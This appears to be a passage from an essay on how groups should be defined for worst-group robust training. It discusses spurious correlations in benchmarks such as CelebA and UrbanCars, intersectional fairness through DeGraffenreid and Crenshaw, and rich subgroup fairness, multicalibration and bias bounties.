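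The CelebA groups complicate the explanation because, unlike those in the two-group example, their false cues point in opposite directions. Being a man predicts dark hair in group 1, while being a woman predicts it in group 2. By the published counts, a mixture of about 31% group 1 and 69% group 2 would cancel the correlation, making blond hair equally common among men and women at about 8%. The partition still fails Zhou and colleagues' test because no mixture makes all four combinations equally common. Blond men get at most 2.7% of the weight, even if group 2 gets all of it. Group DRO also won't necessarily settle on the mixture that cancels the correlation, because it gives more weight to groups with high loss. On MultiNLI, no mixture cancels the correlation. With the weights that make the two sets of negation words equally informative, contradictions still make up about 76% of the pairs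 with negation, compared with 30% of those without.

### Reweighting inside the groups

Zhou and colleagues' repair, group-conditional DRO, also reweights the examples inside each group. At intervals during training, the algorithm ranks the examples in each group by loss. It gives the fraction with the highest losses a weight of 1/β, where β is a setting between 0 and 1, and gives every other example a weight equal to its group's share of the data. The fraction is smaller for larger groups, which keeps them from dominating.

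On CelebA, β was 0.1, so in group 2 the method gives a weight of 10 to the 7% of images with the highest losses and about 0.32 to the rest. If all 1,387 blond men are among those images, their share of the group's weight rises from 2.7% to about 27%. This probably explains most of the gap between 46.0% and 82.9% in the table. Zhou and colleagues tracked the weights on MultiNLI and found that their method emphasized pairs with negation that were not contradictions, the examples that weaken the false cue. Group DRO instead concentrated on the large group without negation.

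The repair lowered average accuracy on the imperfect groups, from about 96% to 89% on CelebA and from about 79% to 72% on the tweets. It also worked less consistently on the tweets, where worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of almost seven points across runs.

Zhou and colleagues' method still requires knowing the cause of the errors. They selected all their models by worst-group accuracy on clean validation groups, so they used the correct attributes to choose settings and stopping points even when training did not use them. Idrissi and colleagues had found that removing group labels from validation lowered every method's score by at least 10 points on average. The 82.9% result therefore shows what the method can do for a developer with a poor training partition but a good validation set, and is weak evidence for a developer whose validation set is also poor.

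### Unknown and multiple causes

The main objection to this view is that developers must know the false cue before training, and there may be more than one. Knowing the cue approximately can be enough. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four distractors (eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face). Crossing these five attributes with hair color produced 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% worst-group accuracy on the four usual groups, compared with 86.7% when it used gender and 37.8% for ERM. However, the researchers could choose a good substitute because they already knew that gender was the attribute to approximate.

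Protecting every combination of several attributes is harder. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) divided CelebA into 32 groups by combining blond hair, gender and three other attributes, and group DRO's accuracy on the worst group was 0.0%. This is consistent with the earlier result, because Sagawa and colleagues trained on 64 groups but measured accuracy on only four larger ones. Gender is also not the only possible cause of errors in these photographs. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) examined seven attributes, including heavy makeup, age and pale skin, and found some gaps between worst-group and average accuracy. Several of the seven are closely related to gender, so they may not all be separate causes.

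Correcting for one cause can make a model rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars to test this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022). The model must classify a car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. Each car appears on an urban or country background next to an urban or country object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and object each match the car's type 95% of the time, independently, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of the training images.

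The researchers gave group DRO labels for the background, the object or both, and used the same labels to select models. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when one or both cues were misleading, compared with accuracy on a test population like the training data.

| Training | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
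| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When group DRO had labels for only one cue, the drop for the other cue more than doubled. Labels for both cues reduced all three drops, but accuracy on data like the training data fell from 97.6% to 91.6%. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in three other methods that use such labels. A developer who trains and tests with background groups alone would see only an improvement. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of research on spurious correlations, warns that benchmarks with group labels guarantee robustness to only a few correlations and can miss others that a model learns.

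Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the pattern with a linear model in which the real evidence and each false cue add to or subtract from a score. Suppose the car contributes 2 points toward the right answer, the background adds or subtracts 3, and the object adds or subtracts 2.5, depending on whether each matches the car. With a matching background and a misleading object, the score is 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5, and the model is right. If training removes the background's influence, the score falls to 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the model is wrong because the background no longer offsets the object. When both cues are misleading, the same change raises the score from −3.5 to −0.5. In this model, neutralizing another cue never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower the accuracy of individual groups. The UrbanCars results fit this account, since the drop for images with two misleading cues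 shrank even when group DRO had labels for only one.

The theory applies to training on images edited to randomize a cue, so it explains group DRO only by analogy. Alavi tested it directly on bird photographs with a misleading background, a misleading watermark or both. Randomizing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomizing both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

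Alavi's model also weakens the objection, because developers need to neutralize only enough false cues for the real evidence to outweigh the rest. In the car example, neutralizing the background would be enough if the object contributed less than 2 points. Checking this condition still requires some idea of which cues remain and how strong they are.

Even when developers know every cause, a clean partition can become too fine to use. Each additional two-valued attribute doubles the number of groups, and the rarest groups soon have few or no examples. Alavi added four artificial cues to 8,000 training images of cats and dogs, each matching the label 95% of the time. All four cues mislead in about 1 in 160,000 images (0.05⁴), so a training set of this size would contain 0.05 such images on average. Group DRO reached 34.4% worst-group accuracy, whereas training on images with all four cues randomized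 reached 70.9%. Editing images can create the missing combinations, but developers need to know each cue and how to change it without altering what the label depends on.

Supporters of this view can reply that every method needs some outside knowledge of the cause. Alavi notes that two causal explanations can fit the same training data but imply that different features will remain reliable. Some researchers still try to infer the groups during training, which requires other assumptions about how to recognize false cues.

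### Hierarchical uncertainty sets

A second reply keeps the groups defined by the known cause and allows for unlisted changes inside them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) extends group DRO's uncertainty set so that group shares can still change freely and each group's distribution can also move a limited distance from its training distribution. Group-conditional DRO only reweights existing examples, whereas this set includes examples that are not in the training data.

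The algorithm takes the network's internal representation of an example, just before the final layer, and shifts it in the direction that most increases the loss, up to a limit. It then uses the shifted representation to update the group weights and the model. The limit is $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$ for a group with $n_g$ training examples, where ε is a tunable setting. Smaller groups have a larger limit because a small sample represents its group less reliably. In CelebA, the limit is about seven times as large for the 1,387 blond men as for the roughly 67,000 dark-haired men.

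Jo and colleagues tested the method by changing the smallest group between training and testing. In CelebA, the blond men wore glasses only in the test images. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, and the new method's was 72.1%. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds at test time. The difference there was smaller, with 91.7% for Group DRO and 93.7% for the new method. On the original datasets, the new method was better by about one point or less.

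These results weaken the objection that developers must anticipate every relevant difference, because the training groups were not based on glasses or bird species. But the protection was incomplete, since the method's 72.1% with glasses is 18 points below its result on the original CelebA test set. The experiments also used the correct combinations of label and spurious attribute as groups, so they don't show whether the method can compensate for a partition that leaves out a major cause.

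## The view that groups should follow social and legal standing

On the causal view, gender belongs in the CelebA partition only because it predicts hair color in the training images. Many people who worry about unfair models would split the data by gender even without that correlation, because they start from what a developer or institution owes the people a model affects. For example, a hospital owes accurate diagnoses to women as well as men, and an employer owes applicants of every race a fair assessment. On this view, the groups are the people with a claim to decent treatment, whether their poor results come from a spurious attribute, a shortage of data or badly kept records.

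This view can lead to a different partition from one based on what misleads the model. On this view, a religious minority has a claim to be treated as a group even if no one has found a reason why the model would serve it badly, while a watermark that misleads a bird classifier gives no one such a claim. Supporters can take a first list of groups from discrimination law. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, for instance, covers employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex and national origin.

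### Rawls and the least advantaged

Researchers often trace worst-group objectives to the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that social and economic inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. He thought that people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it would guard against ending up in the worst place. That reasoning resembles the maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst outcome, and group DRO has the same form.

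Rawls compared social positions rather than looking for the single worst-off person. He judged each position by the share of "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, that a representative occupant could expect. He suggested roughly defining the least advantaged as either everyone with no more income and wealth than a typical unskilled worker, or everyone with less than half the median. If a society distributed basic rights by race or sex, those would define further positions. Rawls wanted to judge a society's main institutions, which shape the prospects of whole positions, and he thought a workable theory could consider only a few positions.

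Robert Nozick criticized this choice in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), calling the move from individuals to groups ad hoc and asking why depressives or alcoholics should not count as a group. Amartya Sen objected that a disabled person may need more income than others to live equally well, so people with the same primary goods can differ greatly in how well they live. Susan Moller Okin argued that Rawls's early focus on heads of families hid inequality between husbands and wives. Sen and Okin both identified people whose disadvantage is hidden when they are counted as part of a broader group.

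Rawls gives only limited support to worst-group training. His principle concerns lifetime prospects under a society's basic institutions, but the group with the highest loss on one prediction task may be well off in every other respect. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, defend a weaker requirement they call minimal justice. It forbids holding a model to a lower standard for disadvantaged groups than for anyone else, but does not give those groups extra weight.

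### *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*

A lawsuit from the 1970s shows how a legal claim can depend on the partition. Five Black women sued General Motors and their union over layoffs at a St. Louis car plant. The company laid off the most recently hired workers first, and it had hired almost no Black women before 1973. According to the Eighth Circuit's *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant employed one Black woman before 1970, as a janitor. It hired 6 for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974 it cut its workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378, and every Black woman in production lost her job.

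The women asked the federal district court to treat Black women as a class. In 1976 the court refused and examined sex and race separately. It found no sex discrimination for the seniority system to perpetuate, partly because the plant had employed women before 1964. Those women were white and worked in the department that made seats and upholstery. The court wanted to merge the race claim with another lawsuit against the company, but the plaintiffs objected that theirs was not purely a race claim. In the language of worst-group training, the court split the workforce by sex and, separately, by race, but would not look at the four combinations, so white women's jobs counted as evidence against a complaint by Black women.

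*Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) quotes the judge's two reasons. The first was that combining the two protections would create a "super-remedy" that the law's drafters had not intended. The second was that it would lead to new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", which the judge compared to opening Pandora's box.

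The appeals court did not fully accept this reasoning, but it upheld the dismissal of the Title VII claims because the Supreme Court had just ruled that an ordinary seniority system is lawful even if it preserves the effects of discrimination from before the 1964 act. A finer partition would have made the women's exclusion visible, but it might not have won them the case. Other courts, including a federal appeals court in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), accepted combined claims. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) notes that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission now publishes examples of intersectional discrimination cases.

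### Crenshaw's argument

Kimberlé Crenshaw, a legal scholar, used *DeGraffenreid* to introduce the term intersectionality. She argued that courts had modeled sex discrimination on the experience of white women and race discrimination on that of Black men, so a Black woman could get protection only where her experience matched one of theirs. Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where a car from either street, or cars from both, can injure someone standing in the middle. She also pointed out that white men who sue for reverse discrimination usually bring a combined claim too. If they had to sue separately, they could prove neither race discrimination, because white women do not suffer it, nor sex discrimination, because Black men do not. She found no court that had rejected such a case for combining race and sex.

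Her other cases show that recognizing the smaller group can also do harm. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, a Black woman alleged discrimination in promotions. The court ruled that she could not represent white women, because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, and it limited her to statistics about Black women. There were so few of them that two promotions would have brought their numbers up to the expected level, and the court therefore found no proof of discrimination. In *Payne v. Travenol*, two Black women sued over discrimination at a pharmaceutical plant. The court found extensive racial discrimination but awarded back pay only to Black women, because it had ruled that the two women could not represent Black men.

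Crenshaw acknowledged that her criticisms might look inconsistent, since she objected both when courts ignored Black women's distinctness and when they insisted on it. She answered that Black women can face discrimination as women, as Black people, or specifically as Black women, and that the law should allow for each. This calls for overlapping groups instead of a single partition. By the refinement rule, the overlap doesn't in principle affect a training objective based on raw loss, because adding "all women" to a list that already includes every combination cannot raise the maximum. Including the broader group still makes a large difference to the evidence, because that group has more data.

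A combined group's situation can't be worked out from its parts. Gasdaglis and Madva's *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal* reports that in the US in 2013, white women earned 78% of what white men earned, Black men 75.1% and Black women 64%. If the gaps for race and gender added up, Black women would have earned about 53%. The paper also describes an experiment in which participants recommended a higher starting salary for a straight white man than for a straight Black man or a gay white man, but not a higher one than for a gay Black man. Someone who assumes that the group with the most disadvantages always has the worst result will sometimes pick the wrong group.

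### Disparities inside broad categories

The best-known evidence for intersectional groups in machine learning is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classified faces as male or female. *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022) reports error rates of 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, 0.7% to 12.0% for darker-skinned men and 1.7% to 7.1% for lighter-skinned women. The rates for lighter-skinned men were below 1%. Comparing by gender or skin tone alone also showed gaps, but averaging darker-skinned women with a better-served group made the problem look much smaller.

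When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the three companies had released new versions. Their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% on the same group. The comparison suggests that public attention to errors on a specific group led the companies to reduce them, although the improvement may have had other causes. These figures describe products from the late 2010s, but the original gap of up to 34 points is still a standard example, as in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

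The same problem appears in medical records with a single attribute. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) studied 418,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital whose patients could describe themselves broadly, as "Asian", or more precisely, as "Asian – Chinese". This gave 4 coarse groups and 26 granular ones. The researchers tested two established risk scores and three models they trained themselves on predicting whether a patient would be hospitalized, die or need intensive care, or return within 72 hours.

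They then compared the variation in accuracy among the four coarse groups with the average variation among the granular groups inside each one. For the trained models, variation inside the coarse groups was larger in 9 of the 12 comparisons, which covered three outcomes and four measures of accuracy. Smaller groups give noisier estimates, which alone could have produced this result, but variation inside the coarse groups was still larger in the same 9 comparisons when the researchers shrank the coarse groups to the average size of the granular ones.

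The model's predictions for all three outcomes were significantly worse for Brazilian patients, whom the hospital's coding scheme counts as white, than for white patients overall. Brazilian patients were hospitalized less often than other white patients, and the model missed more of those who needed a hospital bed. For hospitalization and for death or intensive care, a granular group's size did not correlate significantly with how well the model worked for that group, so a shortage of data does not seem to be the main cause. The groups differed in their symptoms, in how often each outcome occurred, and in how strongly particular symptoms predicted it.

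Movva and colleagues studied one hospital, so their findings about particular nationalities may not hold elsewhere. They also measured disparities without trying to reduce them. Their results are a strong reason to evaluate models on finer groups where the records allow it, but they don't show that worst-group training on 26 groups would produce a better model than training on 4.

### Where to stop splitting

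If Black women should count as a group, it is hard to say why Black women with disabilities should not. Himmelreich and colleagues count the combinations of three two-valued attributes, a three-valued gender attribute, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, and get 2,592 groups before including age. Kong describes a dilemma in which developers either keep splitting groups or stop at some list and leave everyone not on it open to the kind of neglect that intersectional fairness was supposed to prevent. *Unfairness in AI* (2022), an essay on the Blog of the APA, continues the splitting through class, sexuality and disability until only individuals remain. A single mislabeled record could then determine the result of worst-group training. The judge in *DeGraffenreid* had much the same worry about permutations, and used it to reject even Black women as a group.

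One reply is to use only socially salient groups. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen calls a group socially salient if membership in it affects how people treat one another across many areas of life. This rules out people born on a Tuesday, and it explains why a high error rate for them would seem like bad luck rather than discrimination. But salience varies with the observer and the setting. Black women's exclusion from the St. Louis plant was obvious to them, but the court did not recognize them as a group. Being Brazilian may matter a great deal in parts of Boston and hardly at all in a national dataset. A rule that protects only the groups people already notice is likely to miss groups that are harmed by being overlooked.

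Another reply limits the list to groups with a history of disadvantage. This fits Kong's main criticism of computer scientists, that they combine attributes such as race and gender but neglect racism and sexism, the systems that make those attributes matter. On this account, Black women belong on the list because of how institutions have treated them, and left-handed accountants do not. This gives a reason for including a group but doesn't reliably shorten the list. Himmelreich and colleagues mention Hungarian Roma in the housing market and people of Maghrebi descent in the French labor market, and each history could justify further splits by sex or age. History is also an imperfect guide to present results. In Movva and colleagues' data, Black patients who identified as African, Caribbean or Cape Verdean had fewer chronic conditions than those who reported only "Black", possibly because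 more of them were immigrants. A new technology can also fail people with no history of mistreatment.

A more practical reply is to protect whatever groups the data can support. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, note that real applications often involve 10 to 20 protected attributes and that some combinations will have no examples at all. They suggest limiting the expected number of people who face serious discrimination, without guaranteeing fairness to every group. They argue that a company gains little from a guarantee for clients it will almost never have, and that it might compensate the few people affected directly. Compensation may be adequate when a loan is wrongly priced, but it is much less adequate when a patient is misdiagnosed.

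Himmelreich and colleagues object that rules of this kind can lower the standard for exactly the people who need protection. They examine a proposal by Kearns and colleagues, whose algorithms cover very large numbers of subgroups. It multiplies each group's gap in performance by the group's share of the data and requires the product to stay below a limit ε:

$$\alpha(G)\,\lvert m(G)-m(\cdot)\rvert<\epsilon,$$

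where α(G) is the share, m(G) the model's performance on the group and m(·) its performance on everyone. Suppose that a model is right for 85% of all people but only 15% of a group that makes up 1% of the data. The product is 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007, which passes if ε is 0.01. If the developer collects more data and the group's share rises to 2%, the product becomes 0.014 and the same model fails. A group with a share below 1% could never cause a failure, even if the model were wrong about every member. The rule therefore breaks minimal justice, and it also discourages developers from collecting data on minorities.

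Their alternative sets one minimum for every group and accounts openly for uncertainty, though it doesn't determine which groups to test. Suppose the minimum is 70% accuracy and a model is right for 15 of the 25 people in a group. Its measured accuracy is 60%, with a margin of about 16 points either way. An "optimist" assumes that the model meets the minimum until the data prove otherwise, and accepts it. A "pessimist" requires proof first, and rejects it. With 1,000 people and the same measured accuracy, both would reject it. The pessimist's rule gives developers a reason to collect more data, while the optimist's still leaves small groups with little protection in practice.

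Gasdaglis and Madva don't think any principle can settle the list in advance. They treat intersectionality as a guide to inquiry. In their view, researchers should act as if any category might interact with any other, and investigate which ones matter for revealing injustice. This removes the regress, because nobody has to claim that a partition is final. It is probably the most defensible of these replies, but it would give developers more work than a fixed list. A training run needs definite groups, so they would have to choose some, look for people whom the choice serves badly, and revise the groups.

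### Categories made by institutions

All of these replies depend on records, and institutions decide what the records contain. Movva and colleagues call race a social construct that maps imperfectly onto biology, and the groups in their dataset depend partly on how the hospital recorded race. The US Census treats "Hispanic/Latino" as an ethnicity that can overlap with any race, but the hospital's database had one field for both, so the researchers had to treat "Hispanic/Latino" as a race. Some of the granular categories are countries, and others are regions or continents. About 92% of white patients gave no detail beyond "white", so they form a single group of 117,403 people, while the Cuban group has 250.

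Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, add that most protected characteristics are hard to divide into fixed classes. Disability covers very different conditions, and people report their ethnicity differently depending on the time and place. They may also hide a trait such as sexual orientation because disclosing it is dangerous. Group DRO would treat each recorded label as correct, so its guarantee would cover the people with that label, who may not be the people with a social or legal claim to protection.

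Developers may still need such categories despite the objection. General Motors excluded Black women by race and sex, however artificial those classifications may be, and a company that discarded its records of race and sex could not detect such exclusion. But the best label depends on the wrong that developers want to detect. If employers reject applicants who look Black to them, perceived race is more relevant than self-reported race. If patients get worse care because they speak little English, a record of their language would identify them better than either measure of race.

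### Gaps and their causes

Even when groups are well chosen, a difference in accuracy between them does not show what caused it. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups whose circumstances differ. Suppose that symptoms predict an illness in the same way for everyone, and that the best model errs 5% of the time when symptoms are clear and 40% of the time when they are unclear. It will then err more often in a group with a larger share of unclear cases.

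| | Patients with clear symptoms | Patients with unclear symptoms | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 12% |
| Group 2 | 50% | 50% | 22.5% |

The model makes equally good predictions for patients with the same symptoms, yet its error rate is almost twice as high for group 2. Group DRO would keep raising group 2's weight but could not improve that group's results. Pfohl and colleagues recommend also comparing the groups after reweighting them to the same mix of symptoms, which would remove the gap here.

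A gap can also arise when a symptom is a sign of illness in one group but harmless in the other. Matching the mix of symptoms will not generally remove such a gap, and a model that takes group membership into account can do better. Movva and colleagues found evidence of both patterns. The granular groups had different symptoms, and in three of the four coarse groups, the urgency score that nurses assigned on arrival predicted death or intensive care better for some subgroups than for others.

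Biased records are harder to deal with because the labels researchers use to measure accuracy may be wrong. Buyl and De Bie give the example of a model that predicts crime from arrests. If the police patrol one neighborhood more heavily, its residents' arrest rates overstate their offending relative to other people's, and a model could predict arrests equally well for everyone while misjudging who commits crimes. Pfohl and colleagues warn that when a dataset does not represent the population, both simple and reweighted comparisons of groups are unreliable without explicit assumptions about how the bias arose.

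An explained gap is not necessarily acceptable to someone who chooses groups by what people are owed. Group 2's symptoms might be unclear because doctors examine its patients more hastily. Those patients would still have a complaint, but the hospital would have to address it with longer examinations rather than different training weights.

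## The view that every describable subgroup should count

The causal view and the social view both produce a list of groups, and a model can fail people whom the list leaves out. Some learning theorists would replace the list with a class of descriptions, such as every combination of the recorded attributes. The model must then work for every group that fits one of these descriptions, even if the groups overlap and nobody thought of them in advance.

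Kearns, Neel and colleagues argue for this view in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018) with an example. Half of a population is Black and half is white, each half has as many men as women, and a classifier accepts only Black men and white women.

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 50% |

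A classifier can reject every Black woman and every white man and still have equal acceptance rates across races and across genders.

The same thing can happen with errors. Suppose that half the people in each cell deserve acceptance. The false positive rate, which is the share of undeserving people whom the classifier accepts, is then 50% for each race and each gender, but either 100% or 0% in each cell. The plain error rate is 50% in all four cells, so group DRO with that loss would have no disparity between cells to correct, even on the finest partition.

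Adding the four cells to the list solves this example, but the same problem can arise with three attributes. If the attributes are independent and yes-or-no, a classifier could accept everyone who has an odd number of them. Every group defined by one or two attributes would have an acceptance rate of 50%, and the pattern would appear only in the eight groups defined by all three.

The class of rules still needs a limit because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, someone could otherwise accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to exactly the people it misclassified. They require the class to have a bounded VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of people that its rules can divide in every possible way. Such a class can contain infinitely many groups without containing one for every possible subset of a large dataset.

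### A search for the worst-treated group

For false positives, their criterion is the size-weighted one that Himmelreich and colleagues criticized for exempting small minorities:

$$\alpha(g)\,\beta(g)\le\gamma,\qquad \alpha(g)=\Pr[g(x)=1,\ y=0],\qquad \beta(g)=\lvert \mathrm{FP}(D)-\mathrm{FP}(D,g)\rvert,$$

where α(g) is the share of the population that belongs to group g and deserves rejection, and β(g) is the gap between the false positive rate of classifier D overall and its rate in the group. Kearns and colleagues defend the weighting on statistical grounds, since a sample says little about a group with few members.

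Training is a game between two players, as in group DRO. In group DRO, one player keeps a weight for every group, which is impossible when there are too many groups to list, so this method uses an auditor that searches for one group at a time. In each round of the version that the researchers implemented, the learner trains a classifier to minimize error plus penalties for the groups found so far. The auditor then searches for the group with the largest weighted gap, based on the average behavior of all the classifiers trained so far. If that gap exceeds γ, the learner must account for that group in later rounds. The final model uses one of the accumulated classifiers, chosen at random, for each decision.

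Auditing is difficult. Kearns and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts a label somewhat better than a coin toss whenever the class contains a good enough rule. Here the label is the classifier's decision. Suppose a classifier accepts 50% of people overall and 70% of a group that makes up a tenth of the population, so the weighted gap in acceptance rates is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. Someone who guesses "accepted" for members of the group and "rejected" for everyone else will be right 54% of the time. When a classifier accepts half the population, this advantage over a coin toss is always twice the weighted gap. Looking for a favored group therefore means looking for a rule that predicts the decisions from the protected attributes. For a disfavored group, the rule guesses "rejected" for members and "accepted" for everyone else.

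Weak agnostic learning is intractable in the worst case even for simple classes, such as groups defined by a conjunction of attributes ("female, over 60 and disabled"). Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are populations for which no algorithm can reliably audit a classifier in a feasible amount of time. Auditing may be much easier on real data, where methods such as logistic regression often learn rules that are hard to learn in theory. The equivalence between auditing and learning holds for each dataset separately, so a method that can predict the decisions can also find the unfairness. If an auditor finds a badly treated group, that is good evidence against the model, but a poor search can miss such a group.

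### The experiments

Kearns and colleagues first tried the method on records of 1,994 US communities, predicting which were in the top 30% for violent crime. The auditor could define groups by any linear rule on 18 attributes related to race. The algorithm produced a range of models, from one with 12% error and a weighted gap of 0.025 to one with 21% error and no gap. Always predicting low crime gives an error of about 30%, so removing all the measured unfairness halved the model's advantage over that baseline.

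Partial fairness required a smaller increase in error. In a follow-up on four datasets, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) cut the gap on the same data from 0.026 to less than 0.005 while error rose from 12% to 16%. They also tested an algorithm that equalizes false positive rates for one attribute at a time. On three of the datasets, it left considerably more subgroup unfairness than the auditor's method, so gerrymandering can arise without anyone intending it. On the fourth, which concerned law students, it worked about as well.

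The auditor might have missed unfair groups, so the researchers also exhaustively checked 400 groups in a version of the communities experiment with only two protected attributes. At first, 61% of the groups had a weighted gap above 0.02, and the model wrongly flagged mostly white communities as violent more often than mostly Black ones. By the seventh round, the bias had reversed. After about 1,300 rounds, no group had a weighted gap above 0.0028.

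The method was less dependable on income data, where it had not converged after about 180,000 rounds, although it still produced some useful compromises between error and fairness. The researchers also measured every result on the training data, so the experiments are good evidence that such compromises exist within a dataset, but not that the fairness carries over to new people.

### Matching the best model for every group

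Equal error rates are a questionable goal for so many groups. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, warn that as the class of groups grows, developers may be able to equalize results only by making trivial predictions or by deliberately making predictions worse for some groups. Even ideal predictions can have unequal error rates. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, imagine a forecaster who gives one city an 80% chance of rain every day and another city 20%. Over ten days, it rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts were accurate, but on dry days they gave the first city an 80% chance of rain and the second only 20%.

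Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose multicalibration instead. A predictor is calibrated if about 70% of the people it gives a 70% probability have the outcome, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone permits some discrimination. Suppose half of a community has an 80% chance of repaying a loan and the other half has a 20% chance. A bank that assigns everyone 50% is calibrated for the community, and it can turn away the good borrowers along with the bad. Multicalibration requires calibration within every sufficiently large group in the class. If any rule in the class picks out the good borrowers, the 50% prediction violates this requirement, because 80% of them repay.

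Their algorithm repeatedly finds a group and a prediction level where the average prediction is wrong, and shifts those predictions toward the observed rate. Developers can apply it to an existing model with essentially no loss of accuracy, because the true probabilities are calibrated for every group at once. The search is again as hard as weak agnostic learning.

Multi-group learning extends the idea from calibration to losses. For a class of groups $\mathcal G$ and a benchmark class of models $\mathcal H$, the predictor f must satisfy

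$$L_g(f)\le \min_{h\in\mathcal H}L_g(h)+\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } g\in\mathcal G.$$

In other words, no group's excess loss may be greater than ε.

In the earlier example of a hard group and an easy one, group DRO selected Model U, whose excess loss was 0 on the hard group and 0.20 on the easy one. With ε = 0.02, multi-group learning rejects U and accepts Model V, whose excess loss was 0.01 on both. Once a model's loss on the hard group is within 0.02 of the lowest achievable, that group has no further influence, however high its loss is compared with other groups' losses.

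Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, observe that the best model in the benchmark class may differ from group to group, so the learner will typically need a predictor from outside the class. If the groups don't overlap, it can use each group's best model. Overlapping groups are harder, because the best model for women and the best model for people over 60 may make different predictions for a 70-year-old woman. A solution still exists for ordinary losses, since a predictor that makes the best possible prediction for each individual is also the best for every group. Rothblum and Yona's algorithm needs an amount of data that grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 16 groups to about a million multiplies that part of the requirement by only five.

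Multi-group learning can't replace the clean partitions that researchers use against spurious correlations, because its groups must be recognizable from the input. "Waterbirds on land" does not qualify, since it depends on the label, which the model has to predict. Using the label anyway would make the standard impossible to meet. The best model for a group that contains only waterbirds always predicts "waterbird" and has zero loss, so the predictor would have to be almost perfect on every group.

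### Bias bounties

Developers who use these methods normally choose the class of groups before training. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) describes a system in which outsiders propose groups afterward, much as people report software bugs for a reward. A participant submits a rule g that identifies a group and a model h that does better on it than the current model. Because h must show that improvement is possible, nobody can win a reward for a group that is hard for every model, such as photographs of partly hidden faces.

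If the proposal passes a test on held-out data, the developer uses h for members of the group and the old model for everyone else. Suppose the old model errs on 20% of people overall and on 40% of a group that makes up a tenth of them. If h errs on only 25% of the group, the overall error falls by 0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5 percentage points, to 18.5%. If every accepted proposal must lower the overall error by at least half a point, a model that starts at 20% error can be updated at most 40 times. The total cost is also limited if rewards are proportional to the improvement.

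An update for one group may harm an earlier group that overlaps with it. The algorithm then returns the earlier group's members to an older version of the model that worked better for them. Such repairs were common in tests on US census data, but they protect a group only after someone has proposed it. In an Oregon income task, the researchers added updates for young and middle-aged people before introducing a group that included Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, and that group's error rate rose noticeably. In a New York employment task, an intermediate version of the combined model worked better for several racial groups than models trained only on their own members, so small groups can evidently gain from other people's data.

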